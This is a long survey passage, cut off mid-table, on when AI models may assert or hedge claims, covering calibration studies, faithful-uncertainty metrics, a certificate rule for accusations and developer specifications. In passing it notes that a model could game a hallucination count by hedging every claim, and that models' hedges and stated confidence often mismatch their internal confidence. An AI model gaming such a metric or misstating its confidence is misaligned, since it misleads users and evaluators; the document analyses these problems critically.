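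MacFarlane thinks claims about how likely something is cause trouble. If you toss a fair coin and don't look, you seem to know that heads is 50% likely. You also expect that, once you look, you will know it *isn't* 50% likely. Nobody can know something false, so these can't both be knowledge. MacFarlane's solution is that the truth of such a claim depends on the information of whoever assesses it. A model can avoid the problem by naming its evidence: "Going by the one source I found, there is about a 70% chance that it opened in 1874."

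On all these views, a single false answer does not settle whether the model was justified in giving the figure. A long series of answers is better evidence. If a model gives ten independent answers a 70% chance each, we should expect about three to be false, and the chance that none is false is under 3%. But if only 50 out of 100 such answers are true, the figure of 70% was almost certainly too high.

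### One uncertain answer under four norms

Suppose again that the model has one source for 1874. Its developers have told it that dates from such sources are right about 70% of the time, and its own confidence matches that figure. If we treat "It probably opened in 1874" as an assertion about a probability, and assume that 70% is too low to justify outright belief, the norms give these verdicts:

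| Norm | "It opened in 1874" | "It probably opened in 1874" | What the hedged answer requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge norm | Forbidden | Permitted | Knowing that 1874 is probable |
| Justified-belief norm | Forbidden | Permitted | A justified belief that 1874 is probable |
| Reasonable-to-believe norm | Forbidden | Permitted | Evidence that makes this reasonable to believe, and answering at least partly for that reason |
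| Weak norm | Permitted | Permitted | Thinking that 1874 is probable |

Adding "probably" therefore changes three of the four verdicts. It doesn't change the weak norm's verdict, because that norm already allowed the plain answer. Saying "There is a 70% chance" gets the same results, but only because the developers have told the model how reliable its sources are. Without that information, the stricter norms would forbid the figure and might still allow "probably".

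If the bridge opened in 1877, the justified-belief and reasonable-to-believe norms still permit the hedged answer. Whether the answer breaks the knowledge norm depends on what "probably" means. If the word describes the evidence, the model has not broken the norm. On Moss's account, the model broke the norm because it said something false. It has a good excuse, though, since its evidence supported exactly the confidence it expressed.

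Hedging a made-up answer doesn't make it acceptable. A birthday picked at random has about a one in 365 chance of being right, so all four norms forbid a model that recognises this from saying "It's probably 15 June." The model could say "It might be 15 June", but the same is true of almost any other date, so the answer wouldn't help the user.

A hedge does help with educated guesses, like the one about the village with no railway station. A model that can't tell such guesses from answers it knows can call both very likely instead of withholding them, but it then understates what it knows.

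### A hundred answers marked "probably"

Understating becomes a more serious problem when a model hedges everything in the same way. Suppose two models give the same 100 answers, 60 of which are correct. The uniform model says "probably" every time. The graded model says that 50 of its answers are each 90% likely to be right and the other 50 are each 30% likely. In the first group, 45 turn out to be correct, and in the second, 15 do.

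Both models are calibrated, if we take the uniform model's "probably" to mean 60%. But its hedges work like a general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, repeated 100 times, so they don't help a reader choose between answers.

To see what this costs her, suppose that she gains one point for each correct answer she relies on and loses some number of points for each wrong one. She may ignore any answer she likes. Her best possible totals are:

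| Cost of relying on a wrong answer | Uniform model | Graded model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 60 | 60 |
| 1 point | 20 | 40 |
| 3 points | 0 | 30 |

When there is no penalty for mistakes, she does best by using every answer, and the hedges make no difference. When each mistake loses three points, using all the uniform model's answers would leave her with −60, so she does better to ignore them all. She can still use the graded model's 50 answers marked 90%, gaining 45 points and losing 15.

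The AUROC also measures this difference. It is the chance that a correct answer has a higher score than a wrong one. The 60 correct and 40 wrong answers form 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. In the graded model, the correct answer has the higher score in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of these pairs, and the scores are equal in another 750. If we count ties as half, the AUROC is about 0.81. The uniform model's AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

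The uniform model may also have broken a norm, depending on whether the information available to it supported some of its answers more than others. If it supported them all equally, each answer was 60% likely to be correct on that evidence, and "probably" was accurate every time.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) defines a response as faithfully hedged if the gap between the model's confidence in each claim and how decisive its wording sounds is small on average. A model with 60% confidence in every answer could meet that standard by saying "probably" each time.

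The verdict changes if the uniform model had the same information as the graded one but didn't use it. "Probably" then overstates its position on the 50 answers that were each only 30% likely to be right, which the positional norm forbids. On the other 50, it understates a confidence of 90%, which the norm allows. A calibration test would miss both faults because they cancel out in the average. This is a practical concern because models' hedges don't reliably match their internal confidence, as *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes.

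### When a hedged accusation is still an accusation

All this assumes that readers treat a hedged claim as less than a verdict. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, doubts that they will when the claim is about a named person's guilt. In the paper's fictional example, a cabinet secretary has leased public oil reserves to a company on favourable terms and is rumoured to have received gifts from it. A citizen asks a chatbot whether the secretary is corrupt, and it replies, "It is likely that…" Jülich argues that this reply can work as a verdict, although nothing in the record yet connects the gifts to the leases.

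Van Elswyk's account partly answers this, since it entitles the citizen only to become more confident that the secretary is corrupt, not to believe it outright. But most of the harm to the secretary may come from thousands of people becoming more confident of his guilt. On Moss's stricter account, if the chatbot's only evidence were that most officials in such positions turn out to be corrupt, it wouldn't know that this one probably is, just as we don't know that Elwood probably climbed the fence. Greco finds her explanation incomplete, because we sometimes convict people on direct evidence that could be wrong, and her rule doesn't specify when we may stop considering that a person might be an exception.

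Jülich would have the chatbot answer "Undetermined" unless it can produce grounds that the public can check and challenge. In the example, a gift counts as serious under the rules only if it is worth at least $500,000, and the available records put its value between $300,000 and $800,000. The chatbot therefore reports that the secretary held office and awarded the leases, and lists what the record doesn't yet establish. Later, a committee finds that he took payments in exchange for the leases, and new documents show that the payments were worth more than $760,000. The chatbot may now say plainly that his conduct meets the declared standard for serious corruption.

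One obvious objection is that withholding a verdict can also mislead, and Jülich concedes that a persistent "Undetermined" about a named person can suggest wrongdoing. An innocent official may be unable to escape that verdict, because the chatbot would have to rule out every corrupt exchange that the rules cover before it could deny the general accusation. Jülich proposes also assessing narrower allegations, each naming a particular act and payment, since the record can refute those one at a time.

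The case against hedged verdicts is also weaker when nobody is being accused. A patient deciding whether to have an operation needs to know how likely it is to help, and a chatbot that withheld a well-supported probability would leave her worse off. When someone is being accused, it is usually better to report the evidence than to give a probability or simply refuse to answer. "The published records don't show that he received the money" is a statement that a model with access to those records could know to be true. But Jülich acknowledges that how such facts are selected and presented can influence a reader's judgment, and listing only the incriminating ones would in effect accuse the person.

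## Do current models hedge in line with their own confidence?

Hedges help a reader decide which of a model's answers to trust only if the model hedges more when its confidence is lower. Without special training, current models do this only loosely. Yona and colleagues use the term "faithful uncertainty" for wording that matches the model's own confidence in each answer. An answer worded this way can still be false, because the model's confidence can be misplaced.

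### Measuring the match

Researchers estimate a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often the new answers contradict the original one. Suppose a model answers that a bridge opened in 1874, and four of ten further answers give a different year. Its estimated confidence in the original answer is then 1 − 4/10, or 60%. The method requires some randomness in how the model picks its tokens. If the model always picked the most probable token, it would give the same answer every time, and the estimate would be 100% for every question.

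Expressed confidence is the probability a reader would give the claim from its wording alone. Another language model usually estimates it. "It opened in 1874" might get 0.95, and "It probably opened in 1874" 0.70. A response's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between expressed and internal confidence across its claims. In our example, where internal confidence is 0.60, the plain answer scores 1 − (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.65 and the hedged one scores 0.90.

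The usual metric groups answers by the model's internal confidence and gives each level equal weight, because a simple average over all answers would give too high a score to a model that is nearly always confident and never hedges. In May 2026, Yona and colleagues reported that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. They describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is independent of its confidence.

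That is right for a model that always sounds certain. If its confidence ranges evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap is 0.5. But a model can score higher without varying its wording. One that always sounded 80% sure would get 0.66. One that always said "maybe", which readers took to mean 50%, would get 0.75, above the range for leading models. A score of 0.65 therefore doesn't prove that a model's hedges follow its confidence even weakly. Researchers also have to check whether its wording gets firmer as its confidence rises.

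### Is a hedged error still a hallucination?

Yona and colleagues would reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, and they regard a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis for the user to consider. They point out that we trust doctors because they tell us which diagnoses they are sure of and which they are still testing, not because they know everything.

Suppose a model gets 25 of 100 answers wrong. For 15 of these, its answer changes from one attempt to the next, so it hedges. For the other 10, it gives the same wrong answer every time and states it without hedging. The usual definition counts all 25 errors as hallucinations, but theirs counts only the 10 stated without hedging. They call errors like these 10 "honest mistakes", which a model can avoid only by learning more.

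Counting only confident errors as hallucinations removes a reason to withhold answers that are probably right. But a model could then reduce its count to zero by putting "possibly" before every claim. Yona and colleagues reject uniform hedging, but a hallucination rate on their definition still means little unless the developer also reports how many answers were correct and how well the hedges matched the model's confidence. A hedged error can also still do harm, for example by accusing an innocent official.

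They also argue that faithful uncertainty is achievable even if models never learn to separate all their errors from their correct answers, because a model needs only to detect its own confidence and put it into words. That is plausible, but it limits what a reader can learn from a hedge. On their account, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer again. A reader who sees "It almost certainly opened in 1874" will think she has learned something about the bridge, but whether she has depends on how often the model's consistent answers are true.

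### Which norm does a faithful model satisfy?

Suppose the model gives 1874 as the bridge's opening year on every attempt and doesn't hedge, but the bridge opened in 1877. The answer is faithful because its wording matches the model's confidence. But it breaks the knowledge norm, since nobody can know a falsehood. It also breaks van Elswyk's positional norm, because an unhedged sentence signals knowledge the model doesn't have.

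We can apply the justified-belief and reasonable-to-believe norms only once we know why the model is so consistent. Both may permit the wrong year if several reputable local histories give it, but neither permits it if training garbled the date, even though the model is just as consistent.

The weak norm permits the answer in either case, provided that a stable tendency to give a date counts as thinking that it is correct. It is the only one of the four main norms that a faithful model is nearly guaranteed to meet. But faithfulness is stricter than the weak norm, which lets a speaker with 55% confidence answer plainly. Faithfulness also forbids understatement, which the positional norm allows, so a model that always gives 1874 but says "possibly 1874" isn't faithful.

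Faithful uncertainty is best understood as a rule of sincerity, which requires speakers to sound exactly as sure as they are. People disapproved of Carlos's hunch about the gate even though it was sincere, which showed that they generally want more than sincerity from a speaker.

### Does a model use its hedges consistently?

A model might use "perhaps" for answers it is 90% sure of. That would confuse people at first, but they could learn to interpret it if the model always used the word that way. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for consistent private meanings like this in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. They gave the models questions from 11 datasets, told them to hedge when uncertain, and calculated the average internal confidence for answers containing each phrase.

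Within one dataset, the phrases were fairly stable. A phrase's average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an error of 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. Averages from one dataset were less accurate on another, with errors of 12 to 29 points. For GPT-5, the error rose from 11 to 26 points. Someone who has learned what GPT-5 means by "probably" in one subject could therefore be badly wrong about what it means in another.

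Most models ranked their phrases in much the same order across datasets, but this was partly because the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When they left it out, the rank correlation (where 1 means the same order every time) fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The ranking stayed consistent for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. For many of the others, whether the model hedges at all is more informative than which hedge it uses.

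### Training models to hedge

Showing a model a fixed set of examples isn't enough to teach it to hedge well, because the right hedge depends on what the model knows at the time, and training can change that. Yona and colleagues explain that such a set will contain "I don't know" for some facts the model does know, which teaches it to express doubt it doesn't have.

Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem by remeasuring the model's confidence during training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had models put a numerical confidence score after each sentence of their answers. They compared each score with how consistently the model made the same claim across its sampled answers, and rewarded close matches. They also gave smaller rewards for correct answers and for scores that fitted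 the facts, which discouraged the model from becoming faithful at the expense of accuracy.

The "metacognitive feedback" is an additional step in which the model predicts how faithful its own scores are. Among answers with above-average faithfulness, those with better predictions get more weight in training. The multiplier is 1 + Z, where

Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)².

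If a model predicts that 90% of its scores match its confidence, but only 50% do, Z is 0.84. If it had predicted 60%, Z would be 0.99. After this training, a second language model replaces the numbers with suitable hedges.

The researchers trained their models on 2,000 questions from one dataset and tested them on ten. They revised the faithfulness metric to correct a bias affecting models whose confidence covers only a narrow range, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier range of 0.5 to 0.7:

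| Model | Faithfulness | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5, with a special prompt | 0.61 | 69% |
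| Gemini-3.1-Pro, with a special prompt | 0.70 | 78% |

The trained models' figures are for numerical scores, but they barely changed when the second model turned those scores into words. The trained models also did about equally well at every level of confidence, which a model that always used "maybe" could not do. This is good evidence that developers can train models, at least small ones, to hedge faithfully.

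The table also shows that one model can be more sincere than another but less knowledgeable. The trained Llama model expresses its confidence more faithfully than Gemini-3.1-Pro but gets only about half as many answers right. A user who wants an answer would often do better with Gemini, but one who wants to know when to look something up might prefer Llama.

Another method corrects the hedges after the model has answered. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, first estimate a model's confidence, for example from 20 answers to the same question. They then adjust that estimate using the model's record on other questions, look up hedges that readers would associate with the adjusted estimate, and have a language model rewrite the answer using those hedges.

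Because of the adjustment, this method has a different aim from faithful uncertainty. Suppose a model gives the same date for a bridge's opening in nine out of ten attempts, but only 60% of its answers that are this consistent have been right. A faithful model would say that the bridge "almost certainly" opened in 1874. Yeh and colleagues' method would make it say "probably", which understates the model's internal confidence by 30 points but tells the reader more accurately how likely the date is to be right. The adjusted wording also fits the stricter norms better, since a claim about a probability needs evidence of how often such answers are correct.

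Yeh and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean how little the wording would surprise readers once they learned whether the answer was right. In tests with five open models and three sets of questions, their method reduced this surprise by up to 66% and calibration error by up to 58%. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, surprise fell by only about 22% even with the most effective way of estimating confidence. Three small language models stood in for the readers, so people may not benefit as much.

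### Words or percentages?

A percentage is more precise than "probably", but the percentages that models state without special training are often poorly calibrated. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* compares four signals of confidence with the accuracy of the answers. It covers 23 versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, tested on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by the consistency of repeated answers, then hedged wording, and finally stated percentages.

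Models sometimes gave a confidence below 25% for an answer they had picked from four options, although a random guess would be right 25% of the time. They also tended to give multiples of five, which suggests that they were imitating how people give estimates.

Asking the models to express doubt made their token probabilities less well calibrated. The average gap between those probabilities and accuracy was 11 points when the models just answered and 28 when they also had to hedge. For all four signals together, calibration was best in English, though its lead over French wasn't statistically significant.

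*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results for hedges. Across 80 models, confidence read from hedged wording was better calibrated than both stated percentages and token probabilities, and better at separating correct answers from errors. In both studies, hedged wording did better than stated percentages. Their results for token probabilities differ, perhaps partly because of the type of question. When the multilingual study removed the answer options, which chatbot users seldom provide, wording did slightly better than token probabilities, with an average gap of 49 points against 54, though both figures are very poor.

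### What people and models mean by "likely"

Even a model whose hedges perfectly match its confidence will mislead people if they understand those hedges differently. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, was the first to systematically study what probabilities people mean by such words. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compares the probabilities that models gave for 17 words and phrases with those from a more recent survey of 123 people.

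GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of the 17 phrases, and GPT-4 on 12, so the more capable model was no closer to human usage. Both models agreed with people on "about even", and GPT-4 also agreed with them on "almost certain" and "highly likely". But GPT-4's typical figure differed from people's by 10 points for "probable" and 15 points for "likely". The study appeared in *npj Complexity* in 2026. Kejriwal's summary of it, published by Fortune (2026) and The Conway Daily Sun, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance when a human reader takes it to mean about 65%.

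Those models are now old, and at least one newer model does much better. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models lists of 100 probability estimates for an event such as a flood. The models described the event's likelihood with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the order of the phrases followed the order of the probabilities. Its choices were also within about 8 points of published expert definitions on average. Most of the other models, many of them small, did far worse.

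This test gives the model the numbers, so it doesn't have to detect its own confidence. GPT-5.4's result suggests that at least some leading models can match words like "likely" to probabilities. If such a model still hedges badly, it probably has trouble detecting its own confidence or using what it detects.

The models did much worse when they had to say how *certain* the estimates were. A forecast of a 50% chance is firmer if all 100 estimates are close to 50% than if they are spread out. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, no model scored above 0.40, and giving them summary figures didn't help. They kept choosing moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". The test may be too harsh, because even its most scattered estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, and a careful person might also avoid calling them "completely uncertain". When the researchers scored the answers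 by the spread of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

People don't agree among themselves either. In the multilingual study, native speakers judged how sure an AI model seemed from its wording, giving a lowest and a highest probability. The two were 23 points apart on average in English and 29 in Hindi. Japanese readers gave lower values than others to the most confident phrases, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the weakest ones. Some of this variation may be due to the phrases, which GPT-5 mini had written in each language. But the researchers excluded participants whose readings of very strong or very weak phrases seemed implausible, so real disagreement may be greater. No single table of hedges will suit every reader, and a developer who translates "probably" word for word may change how confident the model sounds.

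### Telling doubt from the style of doubt

A model can produce well-placed hedges without drawing on its own confidence. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare. Because models are often unsure about rare things, this rule would score fairly well on faithfulness. But the model would also hedge about an obscure person's birthday that it had learned correctly, and would not hedge about a famous person's birthday that it had confused with someone else's.

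Liu and Cohan found signs of such a separation between style and confidence. They tried prompts telling a model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that these prompts bring a model's wording, as people would read it, closer to its confidence. In all four models they tested this way, the average confidence behind different hedges became more similar. The prompts may have made the models sound better without making their choice of hedge more informative.

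To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the model's confidence without changing the question. They could ask a model for an obscure person's birthday, train it on documents that mention the date until it answers consistently, and then ask again. A model that follows the rule about rare names will keep hedging, because the name is as rare as before, while a model that hedges according to its own confidence should stop. The documents would have to be neutral in tone, because otherwise the model might learn a confident style along with the date.

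Yona and colleagues mention other approaches. In concept injection, researchers alter the activity inside a model and see whether its reports about itself change to match. They can also test whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a different model does. If the other model sees only the questions and still predicts the first model's confidence as well as the first model's hedges do, those hedges give no evidence of self-knowledge. A third option is a game in which a model gains by acting on its own confidence, for example by choosing when to answer or pass.

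A faithfulness score can't replace these tests, because it measures whether a model's words match its confidence, not why they match. Liu and colleagues' trained models hedged well on kinds of questions they hadn't seen in training, which a crude rule about rare names would hardly explain. But a model that had learned to recognise difficult questions might hedge well on them too, and its hedges would then fail where its own knowledge was unusual.

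## Should machines be held to a different norm from people?

A model whose hedges always matched its confidence would be sincere, but we expect more than sincerity from people who answer our questions. Some writers think we should expect even more from machines.

### Why a machine might need a stricter rule

Jülich's case for a stricter rule starts with the number of people a chatbot reaches. An appeal can correct a decision about one person, but a chatbot's answer to a public question reaches many people who will never challenge it.

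Reach also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have an independent 2% chance of misremembering a dose. About 20 will get it wrong, and their colleagues may notice the discrepancy. If all 1,000 instead ask one model, which has a 2% chance of having learned the wrong dose, the expected number of errors is still 20. But now there is a 98% chance that none of the doctors gets it wrong and a 2% chance that all of them do, with no disagreement to alert them.

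There may also be nobody to answer for a machine's claim, which is the responsibility gap that Löhr describes. Journalists and experts usually speak under their own names, and if they are wrong they can lose their reputation or be successfully sued. Jülich argues that when no one bears that risk, people must be able to challenge a machine's grounds when it makes the claim.

The public consequences can be serious. Jülich cites Lin and colleagues (2025), who found that language models can shift voters' preferences mainly by supplying factual claims, some of them incorrect. We can't count on readers to catch the mistakes. In Knor and colleagues' (2026) experiment on political searches, adding cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer.

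Each of these reasons also applies to some human communication, and none applies to everything machines say. A television station reaches millions, and an anonymous leaflet has no author to question. A chatbot that tells one person how long to boil an egg raises none of these worries. Jülich limits the stricter rule to high-stakes uses, where answers can affect public debate or someone's health, liberty or legal status. Wide reach also has an advantage, because a developer who corrects a model corrects it for everyone at once.

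### Negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) made an early proposal for a separate standard. Rules against lying depend on the speaker's intent, which is hard to establish for a machine. The paper suggested that AI systems should instead avoid "negligent falsehoods", false statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. An invented birthday would usually count as negligent, but a wrong treaty date repeated in hundreds of respectable texts would not.

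This standard is easier to enforce than a norm of assertion because nobody has to find out what the machine believes. It is also more lenient in one respect. A model that invents a birthday and happens to be right breaks the knowledge norm and both norms of justification, but it hasn't been negligent in this sense because it hasn't produced a falsehood. The standard can rise as systems improve, since what a system should have recognised depends on what such systems can do.

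*Truthful AI* also called for institutions to evaluate systems before and after release. It warned that political interests might capture these institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda.

Courts have since considered a related question about fault. In the Georgia case, OpenAI won partly because the court found that it was not at fault. Several 2026 proposals focus on the grounds for a claim, whether or not the claim is false. As Jülich describes them, Wu wants to evaluate models by how they present claims, including whether the evidence is admissible, and Ren's system makes an empirical claim only when a computer-checked proof ties it to evidence from its tools. Jülich's own proposal extends this approach to public controversies.

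### A certificate for each verdict

Under Jülich's rule, a system may assert or deny a high-stakes claim only if it can produce a certificate of its grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined".

The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that we may assert a mathematical claim only once we have a construction that establishes it. For example, nobody has proved or refuted the claim that the digit 7 appears infinitely often in the decimal expansion of π. In classical logic we can still say that the claim is either true or not true, but Brouwer thought we weren't entitled to say even that. Jülich adopts Brouwer's restriction on assertion but not his view of truth. "Undetermined" means that the system isn't entitled to a verdict, not that the claim is neither true nor false.

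A certificate states the claim, the grounds for it, the assumptions behind those grounds, and where and when the evidence was obtained. It must also apply to the case at hand. For example, a genuine committee report is useless if it concerns a different lease. For a certificate to be contestable, the system's operator must declare who may demand a review, what they may challenge, and how a successful challenge changes the verdict.

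If the system has adequate certificates for both sides, it must also answer "Undetermined" and explain why. For example, it may lack public evidence or have run out of computing time.

In the fictional case of the cabinet secretary who leased out public oil reserves, the declared standard for serious corruption has several parts. Official records establish the first two from the start, and a congressional committee's report later settles the other four:

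| What the system must establish | At first | After the committee's report |
|---|---|---|
| He held office | Established | Established |
| He awarded the leases | Established | Established |
| The terms were favourable | Not established | Established by lease valuations |
| He received the benefit | Not established | Established by subpoenaed records |
| It was worth at least $500,000 | Unsettled: $300,000 to $800,000 | Established: $760,000 to $840,000 |
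| He received it in exchange for the leases | Not established | Established by the committee's finding |

The midpoint of the first valuation is $550,000, so a system that relied on its best estimate would report that the gift met the threshold. But the gift may have been worth only $300,000, and under the rule the system can't ignore that possibility. Even the lowest figure in the second valuation is above $500,000, so the gift met the threshold. A range of $300,000 to $450,000 would have shown that it didn't.

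The top of the range rises from $800,000 to $840,000 because the second valuation is a new one based on fuller records, not just a more precise version of the first.

The valuation settles only one part of the standard. If the committee had established everything except that the payments were made in exchange for the leases, the system would still have to answer "Undetermined".

Once the system asserts that he was corrupt, a citizen can accept the committee's finding and still ask who set the threshold at $500,000 and why, a choice that a confidence score would have hidden.

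### Why the system can't always answer yes or no

Suppose a developer promises that a system will answer yes or no to every question within its scope and support each answer with a valid certificate. Jülich's "design lemma" shows that anyone who has such a system also has a procedure for settling all those questions with evidence.

To prove this, we ask the system any question in scope. The first promise guarantees that it stops and gives an answer, and the second guarantees that the record of its work contains a valid certificate for that answer. Because the record is finite and we can check each certificate in it, we can search until we find a valid one. We then have both the answer and its justification.

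The lemma's contrapositive is more useful. If no procedure can settle every question with the available evidence and computing power, no system can keep both promises. The developer must then allow verdicts without certificates, treat a failure to prove guilt as proof of innocence, exclude the hard questions, or allow "Undetermined" as an answer.

The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and Jülich says it matters because of the commitments it exposes. The result doesn't show that certificates are worth demanding. It also assumes that a certificate establishes its claim, so Jülich doesn't apply it to the corruption case, where later evidence could overturn the committee's finding.

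Knowing which questions a system accepts helps us interpret how often it abstains. Suppose two systems report the same fall in "Undetermined" answers. The first has become better at answering because it obtained records that settle old cases, while the second has only stopped accepting questions that require a congressional finding.

### Is this stricter than requiring knowledge?

The knowledge and reasonable-to-believe norms require a speaker to have good grounds, but not to show them. Suppose an audit proves that one of three officials took a bribe without revealing which. A speaker can know this, and both norms allow her to say it. Jülich's rule, which follows Brouwer, would require the system to identify the official before saying that one of them took a bribe. That seems too strict, since the public has good reason to want to know that one of the three is corrupt. The system could still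 report what the audit found, because the rule permits certified descriptions of the record.

A good track record isn't enough either. If a system is right about 98% of corruption allegations, that figure is the same for its correct verdicts and its errors, so we can't use it to tell them apart. Jülich allows a certificate to include statistical guarantees, but the certificate must settle the particular claim.

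But the rule also permits some assertions that the knowledge norm forbids. If the committee's members were themselves corrupt and invented their finding, the certificate could still meet every declared requirement, and the system would then be allowed to assert something false. The rule is therefore closer to the justified-belief norm, with a public record in place of the speaker's belief, than to a stricter version of the knowledge norm.

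### What certificates would cost

Checking certificates takes time and money, so the rule is hard to apply where answers must be immediate. The rule would also suppress true answers whenever the available records were inadequate.

An "Undetermined" answer leaves open what to do next. Jülich gives the example of a benefits office that must decide a claim by a legal deadline. Someone with incomplete records is more likely to get this answer, and may go without money while the office looks into it. Jülich wants operators to monitor how often this happens to different groups and to guarantee a quick route to further review. But if a human official then decides on the same evidence, she is doing what the machine wasn't allowed to do. The best defence of this difference is that the claimant can hold the official responsible.

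Free text causes another problem, because a system must identify a claim before certifying it. "He has never explained the gifts" may be true, but in a paragraph about corruption it suggests guilt. Jülich doesn't claim to have solved this and suggests that early systems could use fixed templates. Templates might suit a register of public contracts, but they would remove much of what makes a chatbot useful. The rule also can't prevent a chatbot from misleading people through its tone.

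Someone also has to set the standard, because evidence about the secretary cannot show that $500,000 is the right threshold. Jülich leaves such choices to legal and democratic institutions, which brings back the danger of capture that *Truthful AI* warned about. Publishing the threshold lets citizens object, but only if they have the means to do so.

### Should the norm depend on the setting instead?

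One argument for holding machines and people to the same norm is that their sentences appear in the same documents. Someone reading an office birthday list can't tell which dates came from a chatbot. If machines needed less evidence than people to state a date without hedging, she would trust some of the dates too much. This is a good argument against a looser norm for machines. It is less persuasive against a stricter one, which would leave her with fewer dates but wouldn't make her trust them too much.

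Perhaps the norm should also vary with the conversation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that no single standard of truth can cover everything a chatbot says. A statement that it is raining in London is true or false, but we evaluate a promise by whether the speaker keeps it, and advice by whether it serves a goal the listener has reason to pursue.

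Even for factual statements, the standard depends on what the conversation is for. Grice's maxim of quality tells speakers not to say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is adequate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare three settings within science. A journal article needs precise claims, most of them supported, a school textbook may simplify, and two scientists planning an experiment may exchange untested hunches. A chatbot could reasonably offer the scientists the hunch "The enzyme is probably unstable at that temperature", but it would be wrong to put that hunch in the article.

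The standard also depends on the harm that mistakes cause. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe Heather Douglas's work on toxic chemicals. If scientists demand overwhelming evidence before they call a chemical toxic, they will rarely condemn a safe one, which benefits manufacturers, but they will more often pass a dangerous one as safe, which harms consumers. A chatbot that answered "Undetermined" would avoid calling the dangerous chemical safe, but shops might go on selling it. A high standard of evidence can therefore favour one side even when the system gives no verdict.

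For political debate, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put more weight on civility, sincerity and a willingness to give reasons. Accuracy hardly matters in storytelling, where a chatbot playing a character may make promises or express feelings that would be inappropriate elsewhere.

These settings are hard to keep apart in practice. A user might ask for a satirical sketch about the secretary, which calls for invention, and then ask whether he really took the money, which calls for evidence. Someone could also use a story as a pretext for spreading a false accusation, a risk that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention, citing *Truthful AI*. They suggest that chatbots could help by making the relevant context explicit. Labelling the sketch as satire would help the user, but not someone who later saw a copy without the label.

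Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also treat machines somewhat differently from people. They say a chatbot has no right to free speech, and that it should probably avoid making promises if it has no lasting memory or no means of keeping them. These points limit which speech acts a chatbot should perform, but they don't imply that its factual claims need better evidence than a person's in the same setting.

This view is compatible with much of Jülich's, since both make the standard depend on how people will use the answer. Neither view settles what should happen when a person takes responsibility for a machine's claim. If a journalist checks the chatbot's accusation and publishes it under her own name, readers have someone to hold to account, and the case for a special rule is weaker. Jülich would reply that taking responsibility for a claim doesn't provide evidence for it.

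### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI reorganised it around five values on 29 October 2026, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

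The closest philosophical norm to this is van Elswyk's positional norm, which requires speakers to signal only an epistemic position they occupy. A model that has one weak source for a date can comply by saying so. Under the new Spec, the model should also approach questions objectively by default and not take a side merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. This resembles the second clause of Lackey's norm, which requires the evidence to be part of the reason for the answer.

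In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz explains that users can explicitly override the Spec's user-level principles, while its guidelines are weaker defaults that can give way without an explicit instruction. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* discusses the early 2025 version, in which "Do not lie" was a user-level rule but "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline. It seems reasonable to let a user waive uncertainty warnings for a quiz, but her consent doesn't cover other people who later read the answer.

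OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes. A confident right answer was best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Unlike the knowledge norm, this counts silence as a loss whenever the model would have been right. But a ranking doesn't tell a model what to do when it is unsure, because that depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Two invented sets of scores show the difference:

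| Outcome | Even scores | Uneven scores |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 2 | 2 |
| Hedged and right | 1 | 1.5 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
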